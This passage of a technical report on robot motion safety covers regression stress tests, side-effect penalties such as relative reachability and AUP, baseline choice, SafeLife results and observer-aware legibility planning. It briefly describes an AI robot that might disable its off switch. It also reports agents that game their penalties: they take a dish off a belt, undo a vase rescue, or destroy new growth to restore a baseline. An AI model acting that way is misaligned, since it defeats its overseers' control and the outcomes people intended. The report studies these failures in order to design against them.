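Here $\bar r$ is the average failure score predicted from the real tests for a few similar situations, $\bar s_{\text{few}}$ is the simulator's average for the same situations, and $\bar s_{\text{many}}$ is its average over a larger set of similar situations. The weight $\beta$ increases as the two kinds of score agree more closely. If $\bar r$ is 0.6, the simulator's averages are 0.7 and 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the prediction is 0.7. If the simulator is useless, $\beta$ is zero and the simulator doesn't affect the prediction. The method then favours situations that look dangerous and differ from those already tested.

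Parashar and colleagues tried this on a real four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands, with 30 tests per run. About 60% of the tests their method chose were failures, compared with 50% for a rival method. The most severe failures made up 20% of the tests with their method and none with the rival, though these figures come from only two runs of each method. On a set of driving scenes, failures in the less resource-intensive tests matched those in the more intensive ones so poorly that the less intensive tests added little.

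### Testing again after a repair

A designer who fixes one behaviour can easily make another worse. The imitation policy would probably keep further from obstacles if its designers stopped smoothing the demonstrations, but its path would be more jagged. Lee and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for aircraft. Earlier warnings would prevent some near-collisions caused by sudden manoeuvres, but they would also produce more alerts, most of them for manoeuvres that never happen.

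Every measure therefore needs another test after each change. Zhou and colleagues define six basic kinds of behaviour. Sampling both the high and the low end of each would take 12 to 36 hours at their speeds, or less on several computers at once. They also suggest measuring the difference between two controllers directly, for example

$$b=\text{jerk}_{\text{new}}-\text{jerk}_{\text{old}},$$

so that RoCUS would look for likely situations in which the new version is worse. They leave this to future work.

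Lee and colleagues had already used stress testing for this kind of comparison. They ran ACAS X alongside the older system it was to replace, and rewarded the search for finding near-collisions that happened with only one of them. Among 27,000 simulated encounters, 28 ended in a near-collision with the new system but not with the old one. When they reversed the roles, the search found 39 that happened only with the old system. The new system was safer overall, but it tended to warn pilots later. This avoided needless alerts but sometimes left too little time when aircraft were climbing or descending fast.

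## General penalties for side effects, tested on motion

Designers face the same limit as testers, since they can penalise only the effects that someone has thought to list. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such effect.

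"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests penalising change in general. People have usually arranged a room the way they like it, so an arbitrary change is more likely to be bad than good. The same changes are also bad in many different tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over the furniture, so one penalty might work for both.

### Why a robot doesn't leave the rest alone

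One might expect a robot to ignore whatever its objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain assumptions it will make those things worse. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. The robot's objective covers only some of them. All the attributes draw on a limited resource, so that a state $s$ is possible only if

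$$C(s)\le0,$$

where $C$ rises whenever any attribute rises.

If an attribute omitted from the robot's objective is above its minimum, the robot can lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the objective. This increases the robot's score, so the score was not yet at its maximum. If the optimisation converges, then, every omitted attribute must end up at its minimum.

Their example is a program that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The first two start at 1 and the last two at 7, for a total of 16, and none can fall below 0. If the program optimises only revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1, when variety and well-being reach 0. The general theorem also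 requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, and that pushing the world a long way in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under these conditions, complete optimisation takes people's welfare below any given level.

Smooth human reaching is a counterexample to the idea that omitted properties always suffer, because it breaks the assumption about $C$. In the minimum-variance model, abrupt commands add noise, so the arm can't become more accurate by moving less smoothly. Clearance in Hao's experiment does fit the assumption, because every centimetre of it lengthened the path. The arm trained without a proximity term gave up nearly all of it. Legibility can help or hinder within one task. When a robot and a person had to press matching buttons, a small swing of the arm saved the pair time, but a larger one slowed them down. Whether an omitted property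 is likely to suffer therefore depends on whether the robot could do its task better with less of it.

Adding terms to a reward can also backfire. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that if a reward gives even a little credit for something useful only as a step towards the goal, the best policy may stay at that step forever. The agent that stood at the water and drank instead of fetching food had a reward with a similar fault.

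### Two penalties in a room of six cells

Suppose a room has two rows of three cells. A robot starts in the top left cell and has to reach the top right one, with a vase in the cell between them. Driving straight across takes two steps but breaks the vase, while going around through the bottom row takes four. Each step carries a penalty of 1.

Each state consists of the robot's position and whether the vase is broken. This world has 11 states: five with the vase whole, since the robot can't share the vase's cell, and six with it broken.

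Relative reachability, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, counts the states that an action has put out of reach. It compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$, such as the one the robot would be in if it had stood still for the last step:

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

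Here $|S|$ is the number of states. In the simplest version, $R(x;y)$ is 1 if the robot can get from $x$ to $y$ in any number of steps and 0 if it can't. A discounted version also lowers $R$ when $y$ is far away. The robot's reward falls by $\beta d$ at each step.

The robot can reach all 11 states if it stands still but only six once it breaks the vase, so the penalty for breaking it is $5/11\approx0.45$. Stepping down to the bottom row leaves every state reachable, so there is no penalty. The shortcut saves two steps, so the detour scores better when $\beta$ is above 4.4.

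Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measures how much an action changes the robot's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary rewards, which need not have anything to do with the task. For each of these, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the robot could collect if it took action $a$ now and then pursued only that reward. The reward for the real task becomes

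$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\lvert Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\rvert}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For the six cells, suppose one auxiliary reward gives 1 for each step that ends with the vase whole, and another gives 1 for each step that ends with the robot in the bottom left cell. Future rewards shrink by a factor of 0.9 per step. If the robot first stands still, the vase reward is worth $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$ and the corner reward is worth 9, because the robot can't reach the corner until the next step. If the robot drives into the vase, they are worth 0 and 8.1. The changes from standing still add up to 10.9, and dividing by 19, the total value of standing still, gives a penalty of 0.57. If the robot moves down instead, only the corner reward changes, from 9 to 10, so the penalty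 is $1/19\approx0.05$.

| Route | Relative reachability, total | AUP, total |
|---|---|---|
| Through the vase, two steps | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Round by the bottom row, four steps | 0 | 0.19 |

With AUP, the detour scores better once $\lambda$ is above about 4.2. Unlike the simple form of relative reachability, AUP charges a little for ordinary movement, but the charge is limited. For auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, a later paper on AUP proves that if the robot can get between two states in $k$ steps either way, their values differ by at most

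$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $k=1$ the limit is 1, whereas breaking the vase changed one value by 10.

The example is a little too convenient, since one auxiliary reward was about the vase. Turner and his co-authors instead used reward functions that gave each state a random value, and as few as five were enough in their small grid worlds. Their explanation is that breaking something interferes with many goals, so a small random set will probably include some of them. AUP also penalises gains in ability, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage a robot from disabling its off switch, which would help it pursue almost every goal.

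A simpler measure checks only whether the robot can still restore the baseline state. The penalty then reaches its maximum when the robot breaks the first vase, and breaking a hundred adds nothing to it. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a robot had to push a box out of its way. It could not return exactly to the starting state after either available push, so the simple measure did not stop it from pushing the box permanently into a corner. With relative reachability and AUP, the robot took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could move it again.

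### Choosing the baseline

Both penalties need a baseline state to compare with, and a bad choice encourages absurd behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues tested the obvious choice, the robot's starting state, in a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the robot would have been penalised if the customer ate it. Although the robot only had to cross the room, it took the dish off the belt first.

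Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had never acted avoids this, but causes offsetting, in which the robot undoes the effects of its own actions. In another test, the robot earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step. The robot therefore collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

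The stepwise baseline, which the six-cell example uses, compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The robot is penalised for the rescue once and has no reason to undo it. However, when a robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is not yet broken, and by the time it breaks, it is broken in the baseline too, so the penalty misses the breakage. The program therefore has to simulate what would follow from each choice if the robot then did nothing. With this addition, relative reachability and AUP both passed the sushi and vase tests.

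Doing nothing isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the driver stops steering. Spilling coffee in the car then incurs no penalty, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) warn in *SafeLife 1.0* that a car using such a baseline could rate letting go of the wheel as the least disruptive option. If doing nothing meant holding speed and course, the collision at Tempe would have been the baseline outcome, and AUP would have penalised braking but not the collision. For an arm in the middle of a reach, doing nothing could mean freezing, losing power or carrying on at the same speed, and only one of these might leave a nearby vase intact.

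Following the road would be a better baseline for the car, but defining such a default for every task requires some of the work that a general penalty is meant to avoid. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this research uses inaction as a baseline for measuring impact, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use it to judge whether people end up better or worse off. A penalty on impact can therefore discourage improvements as well as harm. For example, making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a robot penalised for impact will make one only if the reward is large enough.

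A penalty for side effects also depends on how the designer represents the state. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan may count as either constant or constantly changing.

### SafeLife

SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley built as a harder test, has billions of states, compared with at most a few dozen in the grid worlds above. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has. An agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. It gets no points for green patterns elsewhere, many of which collapse if it disturbs them. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

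Wainwright and Eckersley first tried a plain penalty for each cell that differed from its starting state. On a building task, a penalty weight of 1 reduced the side-effect score from 0.35 to 0.21 and the share of the task completed from 48% to 42%. A weight of 2 reduced them to 0.13 and 27%. On levels where new yellow patterns kept appearing at random, the penalty did harm. In a removal task, a weight of 0.5 raised the disruption of yellow patterns from 0.09, about the level of random variation, to 0.91, because agents destroyed new growth to restore the starting state. In levels where the agent only had to find the exit, a weight of 0.1 cut success from 64% to 6.7% without reducing side effects.

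*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress its observations into one number. That number, which had no intended meaning, became the auxiliary reward. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

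| Task | Side effects with AUP | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Building, fewer green patterns | 28% of the usual amount | Higher |
| Building, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Building, with random new growth | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing | About 75% | About the same |

The plain penalty prevented more damage than AUP in the removal task and in the building task with more green patterns, but it also reduced the reward more. With random new growth, agents trained with the plain penalty usually earned no reward.

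These results show that AUP can work in a large world without a list of things to protect, but it was not dependable. It prevented only a quarter of the damage in one task, and the researchers tested agents on their training levels. Four or eight auxiliary rewards unexpectedly worked less well than one. When the researchers raised $\lambda$ far enough, the agent stopped moving, like the cars that faced a huge collision penalty.

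*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring functions in place of AUP's values and adjusts $\lambda$ during operation, using a statistical method that guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The designer still has to define which outcomes are undesirable. The same concerns have spread to programs that operate software, and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes side-effect avoidance and reversibility as earlier forms of the problem it studies.

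### Collisions, jerk and legibility

Of the three motion properties, collision avoidance suits these penalties best, because collisions can cause permanent damage, such as a broken vase. One of the grid worlds in *Conservative Agency* contains a person pacing back and forth. The ordinary robot bumped into them on its way to the goal, but the robot with AUP did not. However, contact in that world permanently removes the person from the grid. A real person recovers from a bruise or a fright, and afterwards nearly everything that was possible before is possible again.

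A near miss has even less lasting effect, since passing a centimetre from a vase makes no state unreachable. The penalty therefore resembles Hao's plain collision penalty, which left almost no margin. It would favour a wider margin if the calculation included the robot's imprecision. In the six-cell room, a 2% chance of clipping the vase would add an expected penalty of $0.02\times0.45$, or 0.009. The penalty would not stop a robot from driving at people who step aside either, or from pushing baskets around as TurtleBot did, provided it could push them back.

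Jerky motion may leave the world in the same state as smooth motion. In the earlier conveyor-belt example, the steady and the alternating commands bring the hand to the same place after every second step. Relative reachability in its simple form penalises neither motion. AUP's penalty is roughly proportional to the distance moved in each step. The steady hand moves 0.2 cm in each of two steps and the alternating hand moves 0.4 cm in one, so their totals are almost equal. A hand that trembled back and forth would be penalised more, but only for the extra distance. If the state included battery charge or motor wear, jitter would register through those, but the discomfort of someone watching would still be left out. A smoothness penalty on successive commands is simpler and measures jerkiness directly.

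Neither penalty has a term for what the observer learns during the motion, and AUP can slightly discourage legibility. In the earlier example with two cups, the straight reach and the reach with a 10 cm swing both end with the hand at the right-hand cup. The swing makes the path about 12% longer, so AUP would tend to penalise the motion that people find easier to read more heavily than the straight reach.

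### Putting the observer's beliefs into the state

One could reply that the observer is part of the world, so their beliefs belong in the description of its state. An unreadable reach would then leave a different state from a readable one. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) take a step in this direction in *Epistemic Side Effects*. They use the term "epistemic side effect" for a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that the robot's objective doesn't specify.

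In their simulated kitchen, a robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooks and leaves. A person then comes to fetch something and can't see inside the closed cupboards. An ordinary robot put everything in the nearest cupboard, which cost the person seven extra actions, or made the task impossible for someone who would look in only one place. To prevent this, Klassen and colleagues added a reward at the end of the robot's task, proportional to the expected value of

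$$V(h,s),$$

which is how well the person will do from state $s$ after observing the history $h$. The state alone isn't enough, because the person acts on what they have seen. With this term the robot put each item back where the person would expect it, at a cost of four to itself. It also walked around a wet-floor sign instead of knocking it over.

The method needs a probability for each thing the person might want and each way they might go about it, and Klassen and colleagues wrote these by hand. In their setup, the person also couldn't watch the robot work and acted only after it had finished, whereas someone judging what a robot is reaching for responds while the arm is moving.

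Merely adding beliefs to the state would make AUP penalise the wrong thing. In the two-cup example, the swing changes the observer's belief faster than the straight path does, so a penalty on change may be larger for the legible motion. Klassen and colleagues make the related point that keeping a person's beliefs stable may be undesirable while the world is changing. Producing legible motion requires a reward for moving the observer's beliefs towards the truth.

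Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, describe a planner with such a reward. The reward at each step is minus the distance between the observer's belief and the ideal belief, which puts all the probability on the true goal. With two cups, the distance starts at 0.71. After a quarter of the reach, it is 0.35 on the straight path and 0.04 with the swing.

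Their planner needs a finite list of possible goals, a model of what the observer can see, and a model of how the observer expects a robot with each goal to behave. It then has to plan over every combination of physical state and belief, of which there are infinitely many because a belief can take any value between 0 and 1. This lets it choose a route on which the observer has a better view. The framework can also include an imaginary robot that acts at random, and penalise the observer's belief in it. That supplies something like the "something else" option missing from Dragan and Srinivasa's formula. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a planner can keep increasing legibility by accepting less efficient plans, so the designer still has to choose a balance between legibility and efficiency.

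By this stage the penalty is no longer general, because the designer has named legibility, modelled the observer and chosen a weight. Amodei and colleagues had suggested the reverse, which is to reduce side effects by rewarding a robot for making its goal easy for an observer to infer. They hoped that actions with many side effects would be harder to interpret. This could fail in the six-cell room, because a robot that drives straight through the vase makes its destination obvious, while the first step of the detour could lead to any cell in the bottom row.
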